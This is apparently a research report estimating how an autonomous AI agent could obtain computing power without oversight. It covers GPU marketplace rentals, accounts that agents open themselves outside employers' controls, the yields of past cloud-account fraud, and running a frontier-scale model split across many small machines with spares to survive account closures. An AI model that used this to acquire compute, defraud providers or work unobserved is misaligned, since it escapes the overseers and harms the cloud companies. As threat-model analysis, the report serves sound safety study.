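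Marketplaces that publish their capacity have reported from several hundred to tens of thousands of GPUs. Those totals mix old consumer cards with the newest servers, and they usually include machines that are already rented out. Suppose a marketplace lists 10,000 GPUs, a tenth of them are in suitable eight-GPU servers, and customers have already taken 80% of those. That leaves 200 GPUs, or 25 servers. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a large marketplace would have room for one copy of a frontier-scale model, and probably several. Renting all 25 servers would cost $400 an hour.

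On these marketplaces, money limits an agent more than identity checks do. Marketplaces commonly require prepayment. The customer loads a balance, the marketplace deducts the rent as the machine runs, and the machine stops when the balance reaches zero. Prepayment prevents an agent from using the machines first and failing to pay later, which large clouds allow. An agent with $300 can run the reference server for 19 hours, and keeping it running costs $384 a day. A single 80 GB GPU, which is enough for a small model, costs $1,440 a month, and consumer cards cost less.

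Interruptible rental stretches the money further. The customer pays less, often around half, and accepts that the owner or a higher bidder can take the machine away at any time. Each interruption may force the agent to download its model again, and it pays rent while it does. The cost of an hour of useful work is then

*hourly rent ÷ (1 − reload time ÷ time between interruptions)*

A useful hour on an interruptible server costs about $10.25, compared with $16 on one that can't be interrupted, assuming the server rents for half price at $8 an hour, is interrupted every six hours and takes 79 minutes to reload. The discount disappears if interruptions come more often than every 158 minutes. If the marketplace only pauses the machine and keeps its disk, the agent avoids the download but has to wait for that particular machine to come free, which could take minutes or days.

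Ordinary rentals also fail. A machine that is online 99% of the time is offline for about seven hours a month, which is tolerable for most agents. But that figure is an average of past uptime, and the owner can withdraw the machine when the rental period ends. Someone renting out a home computer may also switch it off. An agent that kept its only copy of its notes there would lose them.

The difficulty in running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro is finding three suitable servers in the same building with fast links between them. Listings from three unrelated owners don't provide that, however many GPUs they have in total.

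### Accounts that agents open themselves

Providers built most of their sign-up checks for people, and some are now rebuilding them for software. One example is the new sign-up at AWS, which Gaonkar's coding agent used in November. Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, reports that Garman sees AI agents as the cloud's new customers.

Under the older system, software could create extra accounts inside an organisation that already had one, but AWS offered no command for creating a standalone account. In the new version, as Ganglani describes it, the agent calls an AWS tool to start the sign-up. AWS creates a "project" containing an account and returns temporary login details directly to the agent, which can start deploying immediately. Ganglani counts five steps and one human approval.

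AWS's own instructions give the human rather more to do. According to AWS, the customer needs:

- an existing login with Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon
- a name and contact details
- access to the email address behind the login, to receive a code
- a new password
- in some cases, a payment method.

AWS says most new customers don't need the last of these, so much of the identity check rests on the customer's existing login. An agent working for a real user can use that user's identity with a single approval, which is presumably what happened in Gaonkar's demonstration. An agent working on its own has no such login unless it has obtained one.

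The scheme, which AWS announced in September 2026, is also still open to only a limited number of customers, according to AWS's documentation.

According to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*, an agent's login details last for 12 hours. AWS can renew them automatically for 90 days, after which somebody has to grant access again in a browser. AWS holds the user responsible for whatever the agent does in the account, including any charges.

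Real spending starts only when the user moves to the paid plan. Ganglani notes that this step is irreversible and covers every project under the account. The user can set a monthly spending limit of $20 or more, and AWS pauses the project when it reaches the limit. Under a $20 limit, an agent could pay for about 19 minutes on the reference server. But the limit is optional, and a user who lets an agent handle the whole set-up might never think to set one.

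Ganglani worries most about oversight inside companies. An account opened this way begins outside the employer's AWS organisation, so the employer's rules and budgets don't apply to it. An employee's coding agent could open one for an ordinary reason, and the security team might not find out for months. To an agent trying to work unobserved, the lack of oversight may be worth more than the $100 of credit.

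*AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) reports two changes from the end of November to how customers can buy from AWS Marketplace, a shop for other companies' products. Agents can now buy selected software, data and paid access to online services there through x402, a payment protocol for software. The charges go on the customer's existing AWS bill, within budgets set by the customer's finance team. Separately, buyers in the United States can buy some software without an AWS account, using a credit card and either an email address or a social login.

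Neither change gives an agent much computing power. The first requires an account with someone paying the bill, the second requires a card, and the products are mostly software rather than servers. The new kind of AWS account also has little or no access to the marketplace. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* says it has none, while the list of supported services allows only free products and Bedrock. A customer can lift the restriction by activating AWS's advanced features, but then cannot return to the free plan.

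Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, is the exception because the free plan includes it. If a $200 credit covers Ergo, which costs $3 per million tokens written, it would buy about 67 million tokens. The very active agent would take 13 days to write that many, not counting the cost of the text it reads.

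## What account fraud has yielded

Long before AI agents could try it, people were opening false cloud accounts to get computing power, mostly for mining cryptocurrency. Miners' computers compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, largely by guessing, and the winner earns coins. Hardware and electricity normally cost miners most of what they earn. A fraudster who leaves the cloud provider to pay for both can profit from mining that is too inefficient to be worthwhile for an honest miner.

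### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

The best-documented case of collecting free offers in bulk is PurpleUrchin, a cryptocurrency mining operation. Writing for the security company Sysdig, Morin (2022) reported in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* that it had more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Programmers use these services to store, test or host software, and all three let new users run programs for free.

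That was a small part of the operation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later analyzed more than 250 GB of the group's own data for *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* and counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. At the peak, in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five GitHub accounts every minute. Unit 42 places the group in South Africa and traces its activity back to August 2019.

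Each account supplied very little compute. According to Morin, a free machine had two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and GitHub allowed each account 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours. Morin estimated that such an account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that accounts at the other services cost those companies $7 to $10.

It was also a very inefficient way to make money. Morin calculated that the group would need several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing to earn $137, or about an eighth of a cent per dollar of computing.

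Unit 42 found that, besides using free allowances, the group ran up charges on some accounts and left them unpaid. One of the largest unpaid balances was $190, though Unit 42 suspects that others were much larger. At the large-cloud price of $8 per GPU-hour, $190 would pay for 24 GPU-hours, or three hours on the reference server.

### The same accounts in GPU-hours

If every PurpleUrchin account used up one month's free allowance, worth $10 on Heroku and $15 everywhere else, the total would be about $1.45 million. At $8 per GPU-hour, that would buy 181,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one reference server for more than two and a half years.

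But the group was mining on ordinary processors, which per dollar do far less of the arithmetic that AI models need. A server processor that sustains 3 trillion operations a second might have 60 cores, so two cores would do 100 billion. An H100 at 40% of its peak rate does 400 trillion, 4,000 times as many. A month's allowance on one free account therefore equals about 30 seconds on one H100.

On that basis, the 130,000 accounts together supplied about 1,080 GPU-hours, or less than six days on the reference server. Renting that much compute on a marketplace would cost about $2,200.

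Both totals are probably too high, because many accounts may never have used their full allowance. Morin saw the group create and use each GitHub repository (a folder for one software project) within a day or two. Some repositories then disappeared, perhaps because GitHub had closed the accounts. But an account that stayed open for several months would have received several allowances.

Nobody outside the group knows how many accounts were live at once, which matters more to an agent than the total. If accounts open and close at a steady rate, the number can be estimated with a simple formula:

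*accounts live at once = accounts opened per minute × minutes each account lasts*

Unit 42 found that one version of the group's software gave each account 64 jobs to run. If all 64 ran at the same time, they would use up the account's 2,000 minutes in about half an hour. At five new accounts a minute, only about 150 would be live at once. If each account lasted two days instead, 14,400 would be live at once. Together they would have 115 terabytes of memory, enough for nearly 200 copies of the reference model's weights, but split into 8 GB pieces across separate accounts.

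The peak may also have been short. Unit 42's total leaves roughly 30,000 accounts for GitHub and every other service except Heroku. At three to five a minute, the group could have opened that many in four to seven days. Either it kept up that rate for about a week at most, or Unit 42 missed many accounts, which is quite possible because it saw only part of the operation.

### Later abuse of free trials

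Miners moved on to AI platforms soon afterwards. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) described a miner who was starting dozens of machines per false account on Google's service for building AI systems. Each machine had six processors and 12 GB of memory, and Clark thought each one probably earned the miner only a dollar or two before the trial ran out.

Clark writes that these machines came with GPUs, but the commands reproduced in the article only select software that can use a GPU and don't request one. If the miner ran only those commands, this case also involved ordinary processors.

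More recent figures come from the payments company Stripe, which sells a service that detects fraudulent sign-ups. In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 suspicious free trials at four AI businesses and estimated that this saved them $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, the price of one GPU-hour from a large cloud provider. Stripe has a commercial reason to make its estimate high. Many of the trials were also probably for finished AI products, which don't give the user a machine to run other software on.

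Free-trial abuse seems to be growing. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate that it had more than doubled in six months. But that doesn't mean each account yields more, and at $8 per trial, it would take 5,760 trials to pay for a month on the reference server.

### Charles Parks and $3.5 million in unpaid bills

Accounts billed after use can yield thousands of times as much computing as a free trial. Charles O. Parks III took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency.

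Data Center Dynamics' *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports losses of $2.5 million at a company based in Seattle and more than $969,000 at one in Redmond, Washington. The indictment doesn't name the companies, but its descriptions fit AWS and Microsoft.

At $8 per GPU-hour, $3.5 million buys 437,500 GPU-hours, enough to run about six reference servers for a year. Over the eight months of the fraud, those hours would have kept 75 GPUs, or about nine servers, running continuously.

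SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that the indictment alleges Parks persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service, including GPUs. The low quotas that providers set for new accounts evidently didn't limit him for long. He also got the providers to defer his bills, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024).

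But he can't have had anything like the reference server. Nvidia didn't start selling the H100 until 2022, and the GPUs that clouds rented out in 2021 typically had 16 to 40 GB of memory. Eight of the 40 GB GPUs have 320 GB in total, about half of what the reference model needs. The $8 price shows what the same unpaid bill would buy today.

Most of the machines also seem to have run only briefly. The indictment alleges that Parks launched tens of thousands of GPU machines at the Seattle company. If there were at least 20,000, the $2.5 million averages out to at most $125 per machine. At current prices, $125 would rent the reference server for about two hours, and downloading the model onto each new machine could take more than half of that time.

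Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that Parks had five accounts at one of the companies. If this was the Seattle company, each account yielded an average of $500,000 of compute, or 62,500 GPU-hours. Prosecutors say he was twice using a new account within a day of the company suspending the previous one for non-payment and fraud. If he used the five accounts one after another, they lasted an average of seven weeks each.

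Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

### Ho Jun Jia and $5.4 million in four months

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, used the identity of a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games to get computing from AWS and Google, which he used to mine cryptocurrency between November 2017 and March 2018. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) puts the total at US$5.4 million.

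Ho obtained nearly all of the cloud services from AWS. According to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022), he received about US$5.2 million in services there and US$250,000 at Google. AWS kept serving him even after a US$1.8 million bill went unpaid. He was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of data by volume, according to the US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. The victim's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, which probably helped keep the account open.

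AWS suspended the account in January 2018 after failing to get payment, so Ho ran up the US$5.2 million in three months at most. At $8 per GPU-hour, that amount would buy 650,000 GPU-hours, enough to run nearly 37 reference servers continuously for three months. Those servers could run 12 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, at three servers each, or retrain every parameter of the reference model, which takes 25 servers.

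Ho's case is the best evidence that a single false account can, in principle, pay for a frontier-scale model. But it shows only how much a provider once let a customer spend. Cloud GPUs in 2017 typically had 16 GB of memory or less, and the machines Ho used and how AWS had linked them aren't specified in the court reports.

Ho's next attempt yielded much less. The Star reports that he ran the same scheme on AWS with another man's identity and got US$21 worth of services. That would buy about two and a half GPU-hours at $8 each, or about 20 minutes on the reference server.

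Singapore police arrested Ho in September 2019, about a year and a half after the mining stopped, and a court sentenced him to ten years in jail in June 2022.

### Hijacked accounts and machines

Other well-known cases involve accounts that belonged to someone else. In January 2024 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the arrest of a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv, Ukraine (statement reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). Investigators believe he mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency. According to Ukrainian police, he created more than a million virtual computers.

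SecurityWeek reports that the suspect in what sounds like the biggest case broke into more than 1,500 existing customer accounts, rather than opening false ones, in an operation that began in 2021. The owners of those accounts had already supplied an identity and a way to pay. The million machines yielded only about $2 in cryptocurrency each, so most of them must have been small, short-lived or both. Nobody has published how many ran at the same time.

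In another Ukrainian case, from June 2025, police accused a man of breaking into more than 5,000 accounts at a company that rents out servers. The Record reported that the company lost an estimated $4.5 million. That is about $900 per account, enough to buy about 112 GPU-hours at $8 each.

Joshua Armbrust, a former employee of the payments company Digital River, mined cryptocurrency on the company's accounts between December 2020 and May 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

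A case from last month combined both methods. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that two Canadians allegedly broke into the networks of at least four American universities between 2016 and 2019 and used at least one supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. They also rented small servers under false names, but allegedly used them to hide their traffic and send out their software, so the heavy computing came from the break-ins.

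| Case | Accounts | Period | Value of computing taken | GPU-hours at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpleUrchin | More than 130,000, mostly free | 2019 to at least 2022 | Up to about $1.45 million in free allowances, plus unpaid bills | Up to 181,000 |
| Parks | Five at one provider, plus others | January to August 2021 | $3.5 million | 437,500 |
| Ho | At least three | November 2017 to March 2018 | $5.4 million | 675,000 |
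| Ukraine, 2024 arrest | More than 1,500, hijacked | From 2021 | Not published | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2025 case | More than 5,000, hijacked | Suspect active since at least 2018 | $4.5 million | 562,500 |

The last column is the value of the computing divided by $8. It doesn't mean that anyone in the table had that many hours on a large GPU.

### Which cases become public

All of these cases were detected, so they exclude anyone who got away with it. A patient agent that kept its bills modest might also avoid detection. Unit 42 traced PurpleUrchin's activity back to more than three years before its peak in 2022, and neither Unit 42 nor Morin reports an arrest.

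But the record also leaves out most failures. A provider that closes a false account after an hour has no reason to announce it, and prosecutors prefer cases with large losses. Ho's US$21 account is public knowledge only because he also had one worth US$5.2 million. The 550,000 trials that Stripe blocked are probably a better guide to what usually happens, even if some of the blocked customers were honest.

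Failures probably far outnumber undetected successes, so a typical attempt would yield much less than Parks or Ho got. But an agent could make many attempts, and would need only one to go as well as Ho's did.

Human effort doesn't seem to have been much of a limit either. Parks later boasted in a video that he spent ten days writing his software and then didn't work for the rest of the year. He may have been exaggerating, since he was promoting himself as a business guru at the time. Still, an agent that writes software well could presumably do the same work faster.

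The two largest frauds with false accounts are also old, dating from 2017–18 and 2021, before AI companies were competing intensely for large GPUs. A provider with a waiting list has less reason to let a new customer run up a bill of US$1.8 million. Morin notes that abuse by miners had led many services to change their free trials by 2022.

The arrests came too late to limit how much computing the fraudsters got. Providers suspended Parks's and Ho's accounts within weeks or months, and police arrested them years later. Prison may deter other people from trying the same thing, but it's hard to see how it would deter an agent. Suspension works equally well against people and agents.

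### What miners can use and a large model can't

Mining suits scattered, unreliable machines unusually well. In 2021, a GPU mining ether, Ethereum's currency, needed to hold a data file of about 4 GB and could then make guesses on its own. Ten thousand GPUs in separate accounts could mine about as well as ten thousand in one building. Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking* compares the operation to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers in which many small contributions add up.

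When a provider closes one account, a miner loses some future income but keeps the coins already mined on it. A frontier-scale model split across several accounts would stop working as soon as the provider closed one of them.

Much of the computing that criminals steal is also poorly suited to AI, because it comes from CPUs rather than GPUs. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* explains that honest miners prefer GPUs because they mine more coins per unit of electricity. Criminals don't pay for the electricity, so CPUs are good enough, and the cloud machines they break into rarely have GPUs.

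A small model is more like a cryptocurrency miner, because each copy runs independently. Parks's $3.5 million would have paid to run 75 copies for the full eight months, each on its own 80 GB GPU. PurpleUrchin's free machines, with 8 GB of memory and two cores, could have run only very small models, and slowly.

An agent might also do better than a miner. Mining software is unusual on a business account, and providers have learned to look for it. Running a language model is one of the most common reasons to rent a large GPU, so that activity alone wouldn't give a provider much cause for suspicion. But an agent that didn't pay its bills could still lose its account, as Ho did at AWS.

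An agent could also mine cryptocurrency on unpaid accounts, as Parks did, and rent machines with the proceeds. He mined about $970,000, which would rent 485,000 GPU-hours at the marketplace price of $2. That is slightly more than the 437,500 GPU-hours that the $3.5 million he left unpaid would cover at $8. The agent could also choose servers large enough for its model and pay for them in advance. This would be much harder now because Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022, which removed the most profitable use of GPUs for mining. At PurpleUrchin's rate of return, $3.5 million worth of computing would earn less than $5,000, enough for about 12 days on the reference server.

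## Whether many small machines can replace one large server

An agent with many accounts, each providing one small GPU, may have enough total memory for a frontier-scale model even if no single machine can hold it. Software for joining such machines over the internet has existed for several years, and people have used it to run and train large models. How useful the combined machines would be to an agent depends mostly on the delay between them and how often one becomes unavailable.

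### Splitting a model by layers

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the current token, changes the list and passes it to the next layer. Several machines can share the stack in an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The first machine holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. For each new token, the machines run their layers in order, each passing its result to the next. The last machine picks the token and sends it back to the first, which starts on the next token.

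Very little data has to travel between machines. In the Kimi K2 models, the list that one machine sends to the next has 7,168 numbers and takes up about 14 kilobytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection carries that in about a tenth of a millisecond.

The GPUs inside a server usually share the work of every layer, which takes about 122 exchanges per token in a 61-layer model. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a token would take about six seconds, so systems that work over the internet give each machine whole layers instead.

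Prime Intellect, a company that trains and runs models on other people's GPUs, gives a simple formula for the speed. According to Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025),

*time per token = machines × delay between machines + time to run the layers*

Two machines 100 milliseconds apart can generate at most five tokens a second for a single text, even if their GPUs compute instantly. Prime Intellect compares this with a maximum of 121 tokens a second for a 13-billion-parameter model on a single H100.

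### The reference model on 20 machines

At 4 bits, 60 of the 61 layers take up just under 10 GB each, and the other is much smaller. A machine with 40 GB of GPU memory can hold three of the big layers, so the reference model needs 20 such machines.

Suppose each GPU reads its memory at 1 TB a second and each link carries one gigabit a second. The machines take turns, so reading 32 GB of active weights takes 32 milliseconds however many machines share the work. The 20 transfers add about 2 milliseconds, and the rest of the time per token is network delay.

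| GPU memory per machine | Machines needed | Tokens/s at 0.5 ms delay | At 10 ms | At 50 ms | At 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 9 | 27 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 40 GB | 20 | 23 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 24 GB | 30 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 16 GB | 60 | 14 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Delays are typically half a millisecond within one data centre, 10 milliseconds within a region, and 50 to 100 milliseconds between continents. The bottom row's assumption of 1 TB a second is generous, because GPUs with 16 GB usually read their memory much more slowly. PurpleUrchin's free machines, with 8 GB, couldn't hold even one of the big layers.

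At 50 milliseconds, the 20 machines write about 84,000 tokens a day. At that rate, the very active agent would need two months to write what it normally writes in a day. One rented server with no GPUs but enough ordinary memory might write 10 tokens a second, which is faster than the 20 machines even at 10 milliseconds.

The plan works much better if all the machines are in the same data centre. At 23 tokens a second, they could generate about 2 million tokens a day, which is plenty for a working agent. But the agent would then need 20 accounts with GPU access at the same provider, and if the provider discovered that the accounts were linked, it could close them all at once.

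Using many small machines wouldn't save much money either. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, at $0.56 an hour. Two dozen of them would cost about $13 an hour, compared with $16 for the reference server at the marketplace price, so an agent that could rent the server would have little reason to rent the cards instead.

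### Many texts at once

With 20 machines and a 50-millisecond delay, each GPU computes for less than 2 milliseconds of every second and is idle the rest of the time. It could process other texts during that idle time.

Suppose the machines work on 100 texts at once, and together these texts use every expert in the model. Each machine now has to read all 30 GB of its weights, which takes 30 milliseconds, and send 1.4 megabytes to the next machine, which takes about 11 milliseconds. A full round takes roughly 1.8 seconds and produces 100 tokens, or 55 tokens a second and 4.7 million a day. Each text still grows by only one token every 1.8 seconds.

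The machines have enough memory for the texts. Each one keeps the cache only for its own three layers, so its remaining 8 GB or so can hold more than 2 million tokens. The reference server has room for only about 50,000 tokens because it stores a full copy of the cache on every GPU.

This arrangement works well for some jobs, such as generating thousands of practice problems, but mostly not for an agent's ordinary work, because the agent has to see the result of one action before choosing the next. A 200-token step would take three and a half minutes if the 20 machines were processing one text, and about six minutes if they were processing 100 texts at once.

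The machines can read much faster than they can write, because they already have all the tokens of an incoming document and can send them through in large batches. A document of 100,000 tokens puts 1.4 GB of data on each link, which takes about 12 seconds at one gigabit per second if the machines work on different parts at the same time. The server without GPUs would need 36 minutes to read the same document.

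Adding machines to a chain doesn't necessarily raise total output, because each one brings memory for more texts but also delays every token. Prime Intellect calculates that a longer chain helps only if running the model's layers takes longer than the delay between two machines. Running the layers often takes less than 20 milliseconds, so a shorter chain is usually better over the public internet.

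### Experiments with volunteers' machines

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, the first well-known system of this kind. The largest test of Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 machines in Europe and North America, each with a single GPU with 11 to 24 GB of memory. Together they generated 0.83 tokens a second.

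Borzunov and colleagues also ran controlled tests, and the results match the formula. They split the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 across three machines with one 16 GB GPU each, and it generated 2.29 tokens a second when the delays were tiny. Setting the round trip to 100 milliseconds reduced this to 1.57. That added 200 milliseconds to the time per token, which equals the four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds needed to go from the user's computer through the three machines and back. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second did not change the speed.

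| System | Model | Machines | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3, with one 16 GB GPU each | 2.3, or 1.6 with a 100 ms round trip |
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176 billion | 3, with one 80 GB GPU each | 1.7, or 1.2 with a 100 ms round trip |
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 on two continents, 11–24 GB each | 0.8 |
| Parallax, 2025 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 7, with one 24 or 32 GB GPU each | Not given; 0.4 requests a second |
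| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3, with one 32 GB GPU each | 67 across 32 texts, or 2.1 each |

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that runs a model across a chain of machines. The machines were in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. When possible, the software uses the shortest chain that can hold the model and keeps each chain within one region. It handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system called HexGen, mostly because it placed the model's layers better.

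BloomBee, by Chen and colleagues, extends Petals. It generated 67 tokens a second in a test at 20 megabits a second, the speed of a slow home connection, which was 1.76 times as fast as Petals. However, Chen and colleagues simulated the slow connection by throttling links inside a single cluster, which reduces bandwidth but doesn't reproduce the delays of a long-distance connection. In a separate test with Petals on machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, network communication took up 57% of the time.

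All the models in the table are far smaller than the reference model. The closest to a frontier-scale test is Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), which split DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model close in size to the reference model, across GPUs that people contributed, from consumer RTX 4090 cards to H100s in data centres. But the project produced training data in bulk, which is the work least affected by delay, and Prime Intellect's announcement doesn't include speeds.

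### Training over slow links

Training a model across many machines has improved far more than running one that way. In ordinary distributed training, each machine holds a full copy of the model, processes a share of the examples, and exchanges gradients with the others after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years, with each exchange taking eight days.

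DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each participant trains its own copy for a few hundred steps without contacting the others. The participants then share how far their weights have moved:

*shared update = average of (old weights − new weights) over all participants*

A second optimiser applies this average to the old weights, and every participant trains from the result until the next exchange. With 500 steps between exchanges, quality fell only slightly in the original experiments. That would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to 10, and sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would cut it to about 15 months, counting only communication time. The method becomes less efficient as more participants join. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing.

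DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory each participant needs, because each one trains a full copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, one of the largest runs of this kind, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a copy takes 160 GB of memory. Sacra's *Prime Intellect enables sovereign AI deployments* reports that up to 14 machines on three continents took part. Each was a server with eight H100s, the same size as the reference server. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

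INTELLECT-2, which had more than 800 participants, came closer to using scattered small machines. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and participants could generate attempts at problems separately. But each participant still had to run the whole model, which takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and so needs one 80 GB GPU or several consumer cards working together. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

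In a full DiLoCo run on the reference model, each participant would need about 25 of the reference servers. With low-rank adaptation, which is easier, participants would exchange only the small additions to the weights, about 2 GB each time, but each would still need over 600 GB to hold the frozen model.

An agent with only small machines could fine-tune the model by splitting its layers among them, as Petals does. Borzunov and colleagues were surprised to find this easier than generating text, because a training example already contains all its tokens, so they can be processed at once. Their 14 machines generated less than one token a second but could process up to 179 a second in large batches. Fine-tuning the reference model on 100 million tokens would send about 1.4 TB over each link in each direction, which takes a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. So 20 small machines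 might well fine-tune a frontier-scale model in a day but generate text too slowly for it to be much use.

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and thinks much larger ones are technically feasible. In December 2025, the largest still used about a thousandth as much computing as the biggest centralised runs, and Epoch AI didn't expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. Its estimates are for runs with willing participants, whereas an agent would have to get all its machines through its own accounts.

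### When one machine disappears

A model split by layers across machines runs only when all of them are working. If each of the 20 machines is up 95% of the time and they fail independently, all of them are up together only 36% of the time (0.95^20), which is less than nine hours a day, in scattered stretches.

Spare machines solve most of this, at a price that depends on how the agent uses them.

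| Arrangement | Machines | Share of time with the whole model available |
|---|---|---|
| No spares | 20 | 36% |
| Four spares that can take over any part | 24 | 99%, minus loading time |
| Two machines for every part | 40 | 95% |
| Three machines for every part | 60 | 99.8% |

Shared spares are clearly the better option. If the agent has 24 machines, at least 20 of them are up at the same time 99% of the time, and it needs only a fifth more accounts. But a shared spare has to load the missing layers before it can take over.

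| Network speed | 500 GB (the formula's figure) | 594 GB (a real 4-bit K2 model) | 30 GB (one of 20 parts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits/s | 11 hours | 13 hours | 40 minutes |
| 1 gigabit/s | 67 minutes | 79 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 gigabits/s | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 24 seconds |

The split model recovers faster than the single server when a provider closes an account. The agent has to reload everything if it loses the server, but recovering from the loss of one of 20 small accounts takes only four minutes at one gigabit per second. If accounts lasted two days on average, one of the 20 would close about every two and a half hours, and the model would still run most of the time. At Parks's average of seven weeks per account, one would close every two or three days.

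The new machine also has to rebuild its part of the cache. In Petals, the user's computer keeps everything it has sent to each part of the chain so it can resend it to a replacement. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by making one in every 100 transfers fail. On a text of 128 tokens, the failures slowed Petals from 11.4 to 3.4 tokens a second. A simpler system that restarted the text after each failure generated only 0.18 tokens a second, and it didn't finish a text of 1,024 tokens within an hour.

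All of these uptime figures assume that accounts fail independently, which may be their weakest assumption. A provider that finds one false account often looks for others with the same payment details or behaviour. If it closes 10 of the 20 accounts in an afternoon, four spares are too few to cover the loss.

Training with DiLoCo tolerates failures better because each participant has a complete copy of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. As a single group, the chips trained only 42% of the time, but when they were split into four groups, each with its own copy of the model, at least one group was working 99% of the time. However, each group had hundreds of thousands of chips.

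### Whether better methods will remove the limit

Some people in the field think the remaining obstacles are temporary. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that "no core technical blocker" stands in the way of decentralised training. Pluralis develops such methods and has a stake in the answer, but the record since 2023 largely supports its argument with respect to communication during training. Researchers are still improving on DiLoCo; for example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the time participants spend waiting for one another.

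Pluralis has also made some progress in reducing the memory each participant needs. It splits a model's layers among participants, so that none needs a full copy, and compresses the data they exchange by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model and, with volunteers, a 7.5-billion-parameter model. But the reference model is more than 100 times larger, and splitting it doesn't reduce the total memory the agent needs.

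Small GPUs already calculate fast enough to run a large model, so faster chips wouldn't make much difference, but they have too little memory to hold one. Borzunov and colleagues note that a consumer card with 8 GB of memory has the processing power to run one step of BLOOM in under a second, but that holding the model at 16 bits would take 44 of these cards.

Delay is even harder to reduce. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message from New York to London takes at least 28 milliseconds, whatever software the agent uses. The chain also has to finish one token before it can start the next. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) still treats this dependency as basic to this kind of system.

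Speculative decoding can partly avoid this problem. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass, the text needs only a third as many trips around the chain. Chen and colleagues found that this worked over fast links but not over slow ones, where sending all the predictions added more time than the reduction in trips saved. BloomBee turns speculative decoding off in those cases.

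They were running up to 32 texts at once, however, and an agent with one text would send far less data. Ignoring computing time, their formula for the minimum useful bandwidth is roughly

*texts × (tokens guessed − tokens accepted) × data per token ÷ ((tokens accepted − 1) × delay)*

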